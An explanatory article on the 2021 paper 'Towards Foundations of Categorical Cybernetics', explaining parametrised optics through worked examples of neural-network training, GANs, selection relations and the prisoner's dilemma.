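# "Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics" (2021): parametrised optics as a common framework for learners and game players

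## What did the paper set out to do, and what did it build on?

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) is a short paper by Matteo Capucci, Bruno Gavranović, Jules Hedges and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel. It belongs to applied category theory, which takes the mathematics of how processes fit together and applies it to other subjects. The paper proposes a single construction, the parametrised optic, for processes that exchange information in both directions with both an environment and a controller. A parametrised optic is roughly a two-way process with an extra port for whoever or whatever controls it. One example is a neural network in training. The environment supplies inputs and feedback on the outputs, and the controller is an optimisation algorithm such as gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. Another example is a game, where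 the controllers are the players, who supply strategies and receive payoffs.

The authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2021 and presented it that year at the Applied Category Theory conference. It appears on pages 235–248 of the proceedings, which were published in November 2022 as volume 372 of *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science* (EPTCS).

All four were then in the Mathematically Structured Programming group at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Hedges had worked on compositional game theory for several years before moving there in 2020. Capucci arrived at the same time to begin a doctorate, and Gavranović had been doing categorical machine learning in the group since 2019, as Capucci (2023) recalls in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*. Rischel had worked on category-theoretic probability. Between them, they had therefore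 already worked on the paper's two applications, learning and games.

### Categories, string diagrams and lenses

A category has objects, which in this subject are mostly types of data, and arrows between them, called morphisms. When one morphism ends where another begins, they compose into a single morphism. The way a chain of compositions is grouped must not affect the result, and every object must have an identity morphism, which leaves any morphism it is composed with unchanged. For example, sets and functions form a category. Composing a function from customers to postcodes with one from postcodes to delivery charges gives a function from customers to delivery charges.

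A monoidal category adds a second way to combine morphisms. A morphism from X to Y and another from X′ to Y′ can run in parallel as a single morphism from X ⊗ X′ to Y ⊗ Y′, where ⊗ denotes parallel combination. In string diagrams, the standard notation, each morphism is a box and each object is a wire. Joining wires end to end composes the morphisms, and drawing boxes side by side runs them in parallel. The diagrams count as formal mathematics because bending and sliding the wires in permitted ways always yields an equal morphism.

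The remaining basic notion is the lens, which computer scientists devised for updating data. Take a contact card. The forward half of a lens reads the phone number off the card. The backward half takes the old card together with a new phone number and returns a corrected card. It needs the old card because a phone number on its own does not fix the name and address, which should stay as they were. In general, a lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) is a pair of functions

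f : A → B and f\* : A × B′ → A′.

Two lenses can be composed when the second reads from what the first returns. Suppose a second lens, g with backward half g\*, reads the country code off a phone number. To change the country code on a card, first use g\* to correct the number, then use f\* to put the corrected number on the card. The backward half of the composite therefore sends (a, c′) to f\*(a, g\*(f(a), c′)). The backward halves run in the opposite order to the forward halves, and g\* reuses the value f(a) from the forward pass.

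A lens can pass derivatives backwards instead of corrected data. Suppose f squares a number, and its backward half sends (x, v) to 2x·v. Suppose g triples a number, and its backward half multiplies by 3. Starting from 5, applying f and then g gives 25 and then 75. Sending a feedback value of 1 back through g and then f gives 3 and then 2·5·3 = 30, which is the derivative of 3x² at x = 5. The formula for composing lenses has reproduced the chain rule. Backpropagation, the usual method of computing a neural network's gradients, is this calculation carried out through many layers.

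### Games built from pieces

Game theorists ordinarily analyse a game as a whole. They write down all the players, moves and payoffs, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges, Winschel and Zahn (2016) set out to assemble games from smaller ones, partly in the hope of handling economic models too large for the standard tools.

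It is not obvious that this can work. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although a single agent making both decisions would cooperate. Behaviour that is optimal in the parts may not be optimal in the whole, so the equilibria of a large game cannot simply be a pile of the equilibria of its parts. Ghani and colleagues got round the difficulty by analysing each piece relative to every possible surrounding. Their open game has four components:

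- a set Σ of strategy profiles, each listing one strategy for every player in the piece;
- a play function Σ × X → Y, which turns an observation into a move;
- a coplay function Σ × X × R → S, which turns the payoff that comes back into a value for earlier players;
- a best response relation on Σ, one for each context.

A context is a pair (x, k). The state x records what has happened so far, and the continuation k : Y → R gives the payoff for each possible move.

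The coplay function differs from the others, and Ghani and colleagues explain it with an example about buying champagne. You give some money to a friend who knows about wine, and the friend buys you a bottle. You choose the sum, but your enjoyment depends on what the friend does next. To compare giving £20 with giving £50, you hold the friend's strategy fixed and work out which bottle you would get for each sum. Sequential composition is defined in the same way. The second game, with its strategies held fixed, becomes part of the first game's continuation. A pair of strategies is in equilibrium when each is in equilibrium in the context that the other creates.

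The construction recovers classical results. If one places several utility-maximising decisions in parallel and attaches a payoff function, the equilibria of the resulting open game are exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the ordinary simultaneous game. *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (Hedges, Shprits and colleagues, 2016) used string diagrams to represent and compose economic games. Some wires in these diagrams run backwards, and a later textbook, *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023), describes them as representing players' counterfactual reasoning, which flows from the future to the present.

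An open game's play and coplay functions together make a lens for each strategy profile. Ghani and colleagues developed open games without this connection in mind, and Jeremy Gibbons, a computer scientist, later pointed it out.

### Learners that send requests upstream

The second body of work began with a similar question about machine learning. In *Backprop as Functor*, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) asked whether a learning algorithm for functions from A to B and one for functions from B to C combine into one for functions from A to C. They do not if a supervised learner is defined in the obvious way, as a set P of parameters, an implementation P × A → B and an update rule P × A × B → P that improves the parameter given an example (a, b). The combined learner receives examples of the form (a, c). The second component can train on the first one's output paired with c, but the first component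 has no target b to train on.

Fong and colleagues supplied what was missing, a request function P × A × B → A. It returns an input that would have reduced the learner's error, and the previous learner uses this as its training target. Suppose that two learners each multiply their input by a single weight, 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first turns an input of 2 into 4, and the second turns that into 2, but the correct final output is 4. With half the squared difference as the error, the second learner's request is 4 − (2 − 4)·0.5 = 5. The first learner can then train on input 2 with target 5, and a gradient step of size 0.01 moves its weight from 2 to 2.02. The same step on the error of the whole network also gives 2.02.

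Their main theorem shows that this agreement holds in general. Joining two parametrised functions and then applying gradient descent gives the same result as applying gradient descent to each and then joining the resulting learners. In categorical terms, gradient descent is a functor, a map between categories that preserves composition. It goes from a category called Para, whose morphisms are differentiable functions with a parameter, to a category of learners. The theorem requires the derivative of the error function to be invertible. Cross-entropy, a standard error function for classification, does not quite meet this condition, because its derivative is undefined when a prediction is exactly 0 or 1.

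Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, described learners using parameters and lenses. Their parametric lens has two-way interfaces for inputs, outputs and parameters. It passes back a gradient, meaning a direction of change, whereas Fong and colleagues passed back a desired value. This avoids having to invert a derivative and allows cross-entropy to be used as a loss (in the usual version with a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities). The optimiser is a separate lens attached to the parameter side. It can be basic gradient descent or a method that keeps a memory of earlier gradients, such as Nesterov momentum, AdaGrad or Adam. The same definitions cover Boolean circuits, which have no real-valued gradients. The group also wrote a Python library based on this framework and trained an image classifier on MNIST, a standard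 collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was comparable with that of the same model in the mainstream framework Keras.

This last paper is more of a sibling than an ancestor. Gavranović is an author of both, and each cites the other.

### Why a common framework looked possible

The definitions of a learner and an open game match almost line by line. A learner's parameters correspond to a game's strategies, its implementation to the play function, its request function to coplay, and its update rule to best response. Hedges (2019), in *From open learners to open games*, made this correspondence precise by proving that there is a functor from learners to open games. The functor preserves both sequential and parallel composition and maps different learners to different games. Any simple supervised neural network is therefore also an open game, in which a separate player controls each parameter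 and "best response" means taking one training step.

The translation does not cover all games. A learner reacts to a pair (x, y), an input and one correct answer. A player reacts to a pair (x, k), where k gives the result of every possible move, including those not made. Hedges suggested that these counterfactuals are the only significant difference between elementary machine learning and elementary game theory. That is a strong claim about two large fields, although the word "elementary" limits it considerably. Learners and players also differ in use, since a learner is meant to repeat its update rule, whereas repeating best responses in a game typically does not lead to an equilibrium.

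Hedges also programmed a Cournot duopoly, a textbook market in which two firms each choose how much to produce, and replaced each firm's perfect response with a single step of gradient descent. Repeated steps converged rapidly on the market equilibrium. The program was inspired by the theorem but was not formally an instance of it, and one market is weak evidence. Still, the experiment made it plausible that a learning algorithm could replace the goal-seeking part of a game.

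The 2019 note did not explain why open games and learners match. Both break down into lenses, but the functor does not respect the two breakdowns, so Hedges had to verify the result by direct calculation and called this "unsatisfying". A better explanation would build both from the same parts, with no need to translate one into the other. By 2021 those parts were available, with lenses to handle the two-way flow and Para to handle the parameter. Open games still needed some changes because they left the players' own rewards implicit.

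### The name, and the claim

The phrase "categorical cybernetics" comes from a 2019 blog post by Hedges. In the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, he repeats that post's definition of cybernetics as "the control theory of complex systems". He concedes that writers have used the word to mean more or less whatever they wanted, and that it became disreputable in universities after its proponents claimed too much in the 1960s and 1970s. He wanted to revive it partly because cybernetics was interdisciplinary and partly because he thinks the word is "too cool to not use". He includes learning and strategic analysis because they count as aspects of control "with a certain amount of squinting".

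Toby St Clere Smithe, a theoretical neuroscientist at Oxford, used the phrase "categorical cybernetics" in print before the Strathclyde group did. Smithe's 2020 slides for *Cyber Kittens or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* gave a rule of thumb: "If it perceives and acts, then it is a cybernetic system". The formal version in Smithe (2021), which has the same title, is stricter. It requires a dynamical system (one that evolves in time) to realise a generalised open game, subject to a coherence condition. Smithe's main example was the brain, whose cortical circuits run in both directions.

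The same paper contains a theorem that Bayesian updates compose the way lenses do, which widened the family of two-way processes. Suppose a disease causes a symptom and the symptom affects a test result. To infer the disease from the result, one first infers the symptom, using the symptom frequency implied by the disease rates, and then infers the disease from the symptom. The backward pass uses the prior probabilities carried along by the forward pass. Smithe credits Hedges with spotting the correct form of the update.

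The Strathclyde definition requires less than Smithe's. It requires certain ports but does not require any evolution in time, so a game played once and analysed only for its equilibria qualifies. In their conference slides for *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues say they want a monoidal category of processes that depend on an external parameter and send responses back to both the environment and the parameter's controller. Their central claim is that "Para(Optic) is the right setting for 'cybernetic' processes". Optics generalise lenses, and Para(Optic) adds a parameter port to them. Whether the setting is "right" is a judgement that no theorem could settle, so the support has to come from examples that fit naturally. The slides offer four, all drawn as the same diagram with different labels.

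| Process | What travels backwards | What the controller supplies | What the controller gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Gradients | Parameters | Gradient on the parameters |
| Games | Payoffs | Strategies | Individual payoffs |
| Variational inference (approximating Bayesian inference by optimisation) | Observations, turned into posteriors | Parameters | Errors |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | Values | Policies | Value of the policy |

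The paper itself properly treats only supervised learning and games. The other two rows are labelled sketches, and the slides give no definitions or proofs for them. Neither the paper nor the slides include a worked example from classical control theory, such as the thermostats and autopilots that most people would think of first. This gap is surprising given how Hedges defines the subject.

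## What is a parametrised optic, and how does it describe a neural network in training?

A parametrised optic combines Para and optics. Both depend on a way of attaching extra data to an object, which the paper describes first.

### Attaching a parameter

The simplest way to attach a set of settings M to a set of inputs X is to form the set of pairs M × X. An actegory generalises this. It is a category of data on which a monoidal category of parameters acts: a rule, written •, turns each parameter object M and data object X into a new data object M • X. Attaching the trivial parameter I must leave X as it was, and attaching M and then N must amount to attaching both at once. In symbols,

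I • X ≅ X and N • (M • X) ≅ (N ⊗ M) • X,

where ≅ means that a reversible map links the two sides. Keeping parameters in a category of their own looks fussy when parameters and data are both lists of numbers. It pays off with games, where the parameter objects also carry the players' goals.

Para turns a category C of data into one whose morphisms take a parameter. A morphism from X to Y in Para(C) consists of a parameter object M and a map f : M • X → Y. For example, f might convert pounds into euros at an exchange rate m. Suppose that a second morphism, g : N • Y → Z, deducts a fee n from a sum in euros. The composite

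N • (M • X) → N • Y → Z

converts pounds into euros after fees, and its parameter is the pair (n, m). Composition in Para collects the parameters and leaves both of them open.

A reparametrisation changes what the controller has to supply. For example, attaching a map from dates to exchange rates to f gives a conversion that takes a date as its parameter instead of a rate. In general, a map h : N → M turns f : M • X → Y into the composite N • X → M • X → Y. The paper treats reparametrisations as morphisms between morphisms, which makes Para(C) a bicategory. In a bicategory, regrouping a chain of compositions may change the result by a reversible map. In Para(C), regrouping changes only the bracketing of the parameters, for example from ((a, b), c) to (a, (b, c)).

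Reversing all the arrows gives the dual construction, CoPara. A morphism from X to Y in CoPara(C) is a map X → M • Y, which has an extra output where a Para morphism has an extra input. An example is the map that splits a price in pence (X) into whole pounds (Y) and leftover pence (M).

### Joining the two halves into an optic

An optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) joins a CoPara map to a Para map:

v : X → M • Y and u : M • Y′ → X′.

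v has an extra output M, called the residual, which is also the extra input of u. In the price example, v splits 1,250 pence into 12 pounds and a residual of 50 pence. If the pounds are then corrected to 15, u adds the residual and returns 1,550 pence. The composite of two optics has both residuals.

Optics with different residuals can behave identically. In the earlier example, the process squares a number x and multiplies the returning feedback by 2x. With x = 5, the forward pass can store 5 and let the backward pass double it, or double it first and store 10. Either way, a feedback value of 1 comes back as 10. The two versions are indistinguishable from outside, so the definition treats them as the same optic. In general, if h is a map from M to N, applying h before storage is equivalent to applying it after. Capucci and colleagues draw this as sliding a box along the residual wire, from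 the forward half to the backward half.

For sets and functions, sliding turns every optic into a lens. The forward pass can store its whole input, and the backward pass can then recompute the original residual from it. This requires data that can be copied. The definition of an optic doesn't include that requirement, so it also covers settings where lenses are unavailable. Choosing a different attachment gives prisms, optics that can model control flow, where a process takes one branch or another.

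### Adding the controller

Applying Para to optics gives the parametrised optic. It consists of two maps,

v : P • X → M • Y and u : M • Y′ → Q • X′.

The forward map v takes an input from X and a parameter from P, and produces an output in Y and a residual in M. The backward map u takes that residual with the feedback on the output, from Y′. It returns feedback on the input, in X′, to whatever came before, and feedback on the parameter, in Q, to the controller. The residual never leaves the process. (Composing these maps requires parameters and residuals to change places, an assumption that later needed repair.)

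"Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics" interprets the horizontal direction of the diagram, from X to Y and back, as the arena. The vertical direction belongs to the agents, who act on the arena through the parameter port. The residual is an agent's private state, a memory that makes the feedback depend on the action the agent took.

This view of the residual is hard to reconcile with the sliding rule. If storing 5 and storing 10 give the same optic, the optic does not determine the agent's private state. "Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics" suggests a possible remedy but leaves it for future work: lax optics, which would record each slide as extra structure rather than treating it as an equality.

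"Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics" also remarks that agency lies in how someone chooses to model a system, not in the system itself. A morphism of Para(C) is a morphism of C with one input drawn at the top of the box and the other at the side, and nothing in the map marks the top input as an agent's. This is a large concession, because it means that the framework provides no test of whether a thermostat, a firm or a neural network is an agent, and whoever draws the diagram has to decide that beforehand.

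In deep dreaming, one of the applications that Cruttwell and colleagues describe, an optimiser adjusts the picture given to a trained image classifier while the classifier's weights stay fixed, so that a landscape slowly acquires the features of a cat. The network and its derivatives are the same as in ordinary training, but in the diagram the optimiser is attached to the input port instead of the parameter port.

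### One training step

For example, a two-layer network in which each layer multiplies by a single weight computes y = p·x and z = q·y. If p = 2, q = 1 and x = 3, the forward pass gives y = 6 and z = 6. If the correct output is t = 9, the error ½(z − t)² is 4.5.

Para represents the weights as parameters. Each layer is a morphism of Para(Smooth), where Smooth is the category of smooth functions between lists of real numbers. Composing the layers gives the function q·p·x with the parameter pair (q, p). There are no derivatives or backward pass yet.

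Optics supply the backward pass. A functor R from Smooth to Optic(Smooth) pairs every function with its reverse derivative, which converts feedback on the output into feedback on the inputs. The chain rule ensures that R preserves composition. Applying Para to R gives a functor from Para(Smooth) to Para(Optic(Smooth)), which does the same for functions with parameters. The layer y = p·x becomes an optic that stores p and x during the forward pass. During the backward pass, it multiplies the feedback dy by x to get dp, and by p to get dx.

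The derivative of the error is z − t, so the feedback on the final output is dz = −3, and the rest of the feedback follows by composition.

| | First layer, y = p·x | Second layer, z = q·y |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x = 3 | y = 6 |
| Parameter | p = 2 | q = 1 |
| Output | y = 6 | z = 6 |
| Residual | (2, 3) | (1, 6) |
| Feedback on the output | dy = −3 | dz = −3 |
| Feedback on the parameter | dp = −9 | dq = −18 |
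| Feedback on the input | dx = −6 | dy = −3 |

Differentiating the whole network's error directly gives the same −9 and −18. The table also shows a mistake in the paper, which describes the residual as a copy of the input alone. The residual must also include the parameter, because the second layer needs q as well as dz to compute dy. The lens that Cruttwell and colleagues define has access to both the parameter and the input in its backward pass.

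So far the controller supplies weights and receives gradients. Gradient descent enters as a reparametrisation, a lens attached to the parameter port. Its forward half passes the weight on unchanged. Its backward half takes the weight p and the gradient ∇p and returns p − α∇p, where α is the step size. With α = 0.01, the new weights are

q = 1 − 0.01·(−18) = 1.18 and p = 2 − 0.01·(−9) = 2.09.

The port now takes in old weights and gives out new ones. On the same input, the new weights produce 1.18 × 2.09 × 3, or about 7.40, and the error falls from 4.5 to about 1.28. Both updates use the old weights, because the residuals store those values. With the new q, the first layer's gradient would have been −10.62 instead of −9.

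Other optimisers use the forward half, which looks redundant in gradient descent. Nesterov momentum, for example, keeps a record s of earlier updates, and its forward half gives the network the look-ahead value p + γs instead of p, where γ is a fixed number.

The two-way form also matters for deciding when two learners count as the same. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2021 work, points out a small error in the earlier theorem of Fong and colleagues that gradient descent is a functor. Fong and colleagues treated two learners as the same if a suitable one-way map matched their parameters, but their functor does not respect that identification. In Para(Lens), reparametrisations run both ways, so this problem does not arise.

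Most of this account of training restates work by Cruttwell and colleagues, as the paper acknowledges. They had already used the functor R, extended it to parameters and described optimisers as reparametrisations. One difference is that they put the step size at the other end of the diagram, as an initial feedback value of −0.01 on the error. The feedback on q and p is then 0.18 and 0.09, and their optimiser adds these to the old weights, which gives the same result.

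The paper adds generality by replacing a single monoidal category with actegories and lenses with optics. The neural network example requires neither change, because its parameters and data are both lists of numbers and, for smooth functions, optics are just lenses. The example is a worthwhile check that the general construction includes the known case, but it does not show that anyone needs the extra generality.

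Smooth also leaves out some standard parts of real networks. The ReLU, a common component, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its graph has a corner at zero and it is not smooth. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, is not smooth either. In 2024 Cruttwell and colleagues handled both by moving to categories with extra basic functions, each with its own reverse derivative. CyberCat Institute's *Autodiff through function types* (2026) extends the lens account to programs that pass functions around as data. According to the post, which describes joint work with Gavranović, the derivation is new but the method is not, and the method does not revolutionise machine learning.

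### Tied weights and competing networks

Sometimes two parts of a network have to share a weight. The paper handles this by reparametrising with the copy map, which sends w to (w, w). R gives the copy map a backward half that adds the two gradients. Suppose both layers in the example use the same weight, w = 2, so that the output is w²·x = 12 and dz = 3. The gradient from each layer is then 18, for a total of 36. Differentiating ½(3w² − 9)² at w = 2 also gives 36.

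Machine-learning researchers call this weight tying. Convolutional layers, for example, apply one small filter all over an image. Training on a batch of examples has the same form, with one copy of the model for each example and the same weights in every copy. The paper also interprets two boxes with a copied parameter as two appearances of the same player.

The paper's most substantial new example in machine learning, the generative adversarial network (GAN), uses this. A GAN consists of two neural networks with opposing goals. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images. The discriminator assigns each sample a cost, which should be low for real samples from a dataset and high for the generator's fakes. Training adjusts the generator to lower the cost of its fakes and the discriminator to tell fake samples from real ones.

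The paper draws a GAN as two parallel tracks. On one, random numbers pass through the generator and then the discriminator. On the other, a real sample passes through a second copy of the discriminator with the same weights. Gradient descent is attached to the generator's parameter port, and gradient ascent, which is the same lens with the sign of α reversed, is attached to the discriminator's. The conflict between the networks therefore comes entirely from these reparametrisations, and the rest of the diagram would be the same if the two were cooperating.

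The discriminator should raise the cost of fakes and lower the cost of real samples, so ascent alone is not quite right for it. According to a footnote in the paper, the initial feedback on both tracks is 1. Ascent would therefore raise both costs unless there is a minus sign somewhere on the real-data track, and the accompanying explanation does not mention one.

A small example shows why the sign of the real sample's contribution matters. Suppose the generator multiplies its random input by p = 2, and the discriminator's cost is q times the sample, with q = −1. If the random input is 1 and the real sample is 5, the fake is 2. The costs are −2 for the fake and −5 for the real sample, a gap of 3. The fake contributes 2 to the gradient on q and the real sample contributes 5. If the two contributions are added, an ascent step of size 0.1 moves q to −0.3 and the gap shrinks to 0.9, so the discriminator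 separates the two samples less well. If the real sample's contribution is subtracted instead, q moves to −1.3 and the gap widens to 3.9. Meanwhile, a descent step of the same size moves p to 2.1, which brings the fake a little closer to the real sample.

In 2024 Cruttwell and colleagues made the sign explicit. They treat the GAN as a supervised learner whose label is always 1 for the fake sample and −1 for the real one, and these labels multiply the feedback on the two tracks. This gives the update rule of the Wasserstein GAN, which is also the version intended in the 2021 paper. They add that the method fails for Boolean circuits, where adding and subtracting are the same operation. Ascent and descent then coincide, so the two networks cannot be trained in opposite directions.

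The paper acknowledges that it also omits the Wasserstein GAN's limit on how steeply the discriminator's output may vary. Without it, q in the toy case could keep decreasing forever, and the gap would grow without bound.

Cruttwell and colleagues refer readers to "Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics" for the GAN. The paper calls its treatment the first categorical formalisation of this architecture, although earlier work had used Para to formalise CycleGAN, a related system built from several such networks. But Cruttwell and colleagues note that the earlier work did not connect Para with lenses, so it lacked the backward pass described here.

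### The missing feedback loop

A training step takes in the old weights and outputs new ones, but nothing in Para(Optic) carries the new weights, 1.18 and 2.09, back to the port where the old ones went in. "Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics" admits that the structure lacks a feedback mechanism and that such mechanisms are central to cybernetics. This is an awkward omission in a proposed foundation for the subject. In practice, a programmer writes a loop around the training step. A second pass through the example, with the new weights put in by hand, brings the output to about 8.25.

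Cruttwell and colleagues had already sketched a way to describe repeated training steps. They treat each whole step as a map from weights to weights, with the training example as its parameter. This map is a morphism of Para from P to P, so it can be composed with itself, and a hundred copies in sequence describe training on a hundred examples. In the diagram, the weights now run horizontally and the data enter from above, the reverse of the original arrangement. This works for any fixed number of steps, but it requires a second diagram built from the first rather than a loop inside it. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) later developed a general theory of iterated optics, in which a process interacts repeatedly with its environment.

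The paper deals with the gap differently for learners and games. For learners, it writes down the update and leaves the user to repeat it. For games, it omits both the update and its repetition and looks directly for an equilibrium, in which every agent accepts the parameter it has chosen.

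## How does the same construction describe games and their players?

A gradient measures how a learner's error would change if its weights moved slightly. Players in classical game theory need more information because they compare their choice with every alternative. Many choices, such as whether to cooperate or defect, have no small steps between them. The theory also assumes that players optimise perfectly. A gradient step therefore cannot be the controller in a game. Capucci and colleagues instead use a rule that takes the outcome of every possible choice and selects the choices the player accepts.

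### Selection relations

If X is the set of choices and R the set of outcomes, a selection relation is a set of pairs

ε ⊆ X × (X → R).

The pair (x, k) belongs to ε if the agent accepts x when k gives the outcome of each possible choice. The standard example is argmax, the rule of an agent who wants the largest number available. It contains (x, k) when k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X.

Suppose a café can charge £2, £3 or £4 for a coffee, and would make a daily profit of £100, £140 or £140 respectively. Argmax returns both £3 and £4. Earlier computer scientists had mostly studied selection functions that return a single choice, but *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015) allowed several because maximisers often face ties. The single-valued version is mathematically tidier but describes fewer agents.

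Agents can also have goals other than maximising. One example in *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018), by Hedges, is the rule that accepts x exactly when k(x) = x. A tourist office might follow this rule if it wants its forecast x of a crowd to match k(x), the crowd that turns up after people have read the forecast. Whatever the goal, the relation records only which choices the agent accepts, not how the agent finds one or whether anyone could compute one.

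### Choices and outcomes as lenses

The paper's key observation connects these relations to lenses. Let I be the pair (1, 1), where 1 is a one-element set, so that I carries no information. A lens from I to (X, R) has a forward half 1 → X, which picks out one element of X, and a backward half that can only return the element of 1, so the lens is just a choice x. A lens from (X, R) to I has a trivial forward half and a backward half X × 1 → R, so it is just an outcome function k. Category theorists call the first kind of lens a state of (X, R) and the second a costate.

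A selection relation on (X, R) is then a relation between its states and its costates. This matters because lenses already compose, so any lens f from (X, R) to (Y, S) can carry selection relations from one object to the other. The push-forward of ε along f accepts a move y in the context k : Y → S if there is some x such that f(x) = y and ε accepts x in the context

x′ ↦ f\*(x′, k(f(x′))).

In this context, the forward half turns each possible choice x′ into a move, k evaluates the move, and the backward half turns the result into something the agent cares about.

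For example, a shop manager chooses a mark-up of £2 or £5 on an item that costs £10. The forward half of the lens turns the mark-up into a shelf price, £12 or £15, and the backward half turns the shop's profit into a 10% commission. If the two prices would bring profits of £200 and £300, the commissions are £20 and £30. The manager accepts the £5 mark-up, so the push-forward accepts the £15 price. It does not accept a £20 price, however profitable, because neither mark-up leads to it.

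### The Nash product

The Nash product combines the selection relations of two agents. Let ε be a relation on the choices X of one agent, Ann, and δ a relation on the choices Y of another, Ben. A joint context k takes a pair (x, y) and gives each agent an outcome. Fixing y leaves a function k_y from Ann's choices to Ann's outcomes, and fixing x leaves a similar function k_x for Ben. The product is

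ε ⊠ δ = {((x, y), k) : ε accepts x in k_y, and δ accepts y in k_x}.

If both relations are argmax, this means that neither agent can do better by changing only their own choice. The product of two argmax relations therefore accepts exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria, so Nash equilibrium follows from the definition of ⊠ and does not have to be assumed separately. The same product appeared earlier in *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* as the "sum of selection functions".

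For this to work in a compositional theory, the product has to agree with push-forward. Suppose Ann's choice x passes through a lens f and Ben's choice x′ through a lens f′. Pushing both relations forward and then combining them must give the same result as combining them first and then pushing the combined relation forward along the two lenses in parallel. It does, because Ann's context depends on Ben's choice only through the move it produces, f′(x′), and Ben's context depends on Ann's choice only through f(x).

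The agreement holds for lenses that act on each agent separately, but a lens that mixes Ann's rewards with Ben's can change the answer, as the prisoner's dilemma will show. The product also assumes that the agents choose independently. In a probabilistic setting, two players might coordinate by watching the same coin toss, and the paper excludes such joint choices from the equilibria by design.

### Assembling a game

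A game is a parametrised optic with a selection relation on its parameters. With sets and functions, it keeps an open game's strategy profiles (now written Ω), play function P : Ω × X → Y and coplay function C : Ω × X × R → S. Three new parts replace the best response relation:

- a set ℧ of rewards;
- an intrinsic utility function U : Ω × X × R → ℧, which gives the players their own rewards;
- a selection relation ε ⊆ Ω × (Ω → ℧), which represents the players' goals.

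For a fixed observation x and a function k giving the payoff for each move, each strategy profile ω has the reward U(ω, x, k(P(ω, x))). The game's solutions are its equilibria, the profiles that ε selects when applied to the whole function from profiles to rewards.

In the original open games, a basic building block combined a decision with a player who optimised it. Two blocks side by side always behaved like two separate players, even if the modeller meant one person to make both decisions. To describe that person, the modeller had to treat both decisions as a single indivisible piece, which defeated the purpose of building games from parts. In the new version, a decision provides only a choice and a payoff, and a selection relation adds the goal afterwards.

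Each game of the new kind determines an open game. Strategies, play and coplay stay the same, and a profile is an equilibrium of the open game in a context (x, k) whenever ε accepts it there. This translation is a functor that preserves parallel composition.

There is no general way to convert an open game back into a game of the new kind. Doubling every reward of a maximising player leaves the open game unchanged, so the open game does not determine the rewards. Some open games also have no counterpart of the new kind, because an open game's equilibrium rule may depend on the payoff that k gives to a move that no strategy can produce, and U never receives that payoff. Such a rule is hard to interpret as anyone's goal, so excluding it seems a small loss. Capucci and colleagues' claim that their version improves on the usual one is fair for games in which one agent makes several decisions.

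### The prisoner's dilemma with one player or two

The paper uses the prisoner's dilemma as its worked example but gives no numbers. This section uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with Ann's payoff first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates (C) | Ben defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates (C) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects (D) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two decisions placed in parallel and joined to this payoff table form the arena, which is the game without the players' goals. Attaching the Nash product of two argmax relations gives the standard game. If both cooperate, Ann can raise her payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, so her relation excludes (C, C). If only one of them defects, the other can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. At (D, D), either player would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone, so both relations include it and the solution set is {(D, D)}.

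If Ann makes both decisions and keeps both payoffs, the arena stays the same, and a reparametrisation connects it to a single player. The forward half of the reparametrisation passes the pair of moves on unchanged, and the backward half adds the two payoffs. Ann compares totals of 6 for (C, C), 5 for either mixed pair and 2 for (D, D). A single argmax selects only the pair with the largest total, so the solution set is {(C, C)}.

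Two descriptions of this change lead to the same solution. In one, the lens becomes part of the game, which then returns a single total to an ordinary maximiser. In the other, the game stays the same and the lens pushes argmax forward to give a player who maximises the sum of two payoffs.

The paper's answer of {(C, C)} depends on mutual cooperation having the largest total payoff, which is not true of every prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 7 instead of 5. Two separate players still both defect. A single player making both decisions now gets a total of 7 from either mixed pair and 6 from (C, C), so it cooperates in one decision and defects in the other. If the lens also copies one move into both decisions, as with tied weights in a neural network, only the totals 6 and 2 are available, and the player cooperates whether the payoff for defecting against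 a cooperator is 5 or 7.

The diagrams for this example are partly informal, though the calculations above do not depend on them. They show argmax plugged into the parameter port as though it were a state of the parameter object. Such a state is one particular strategy, whereas argmax is a rule for judging strategies. Capucci and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest either finding a larger category in which selection relations are states or treating these relations as decorations on the edge of the diagram.

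### Games drawn as trees

Game theorists usually draw games that unfold over time as trees, called extensive-form games. Each branching point belongs to a player, and each endpoint lists everyone's payoffs. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, a companion paper by Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), shows how to convert any finite tree into an arena with players. Each branching point becomes a decision, followed by an operator that holds one subgame for each possible move and runs the one for the move the player chooses.

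Regrouping then assigns decisions to players, which can change the equilibria. In one of the companion paper's examples, three players each choose left or right, and all choosing left is a Nash equilibrium with payoffs 1, 3 and 1. The first and third players always receive the same payoff. If a single player makes both of their decisions, all choosing left is no longer an equilibrium, because that player can gain by switching both moves together.

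Sometimes a player has to move without knowing which branching point the game has reached, as in a card game where the opponent's hand is hidden. The player must then make the same move at all the points they can't tell apart, and a reparametrisation enforces this by copying one move to all of them. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues proved that the translated game has the same Nash equilibria as the tree, with or without hidden information. The proof for games without hidden information improves on an eight-page proof in Hedges's doctoral thesis, and the result for games with hidden information was new.

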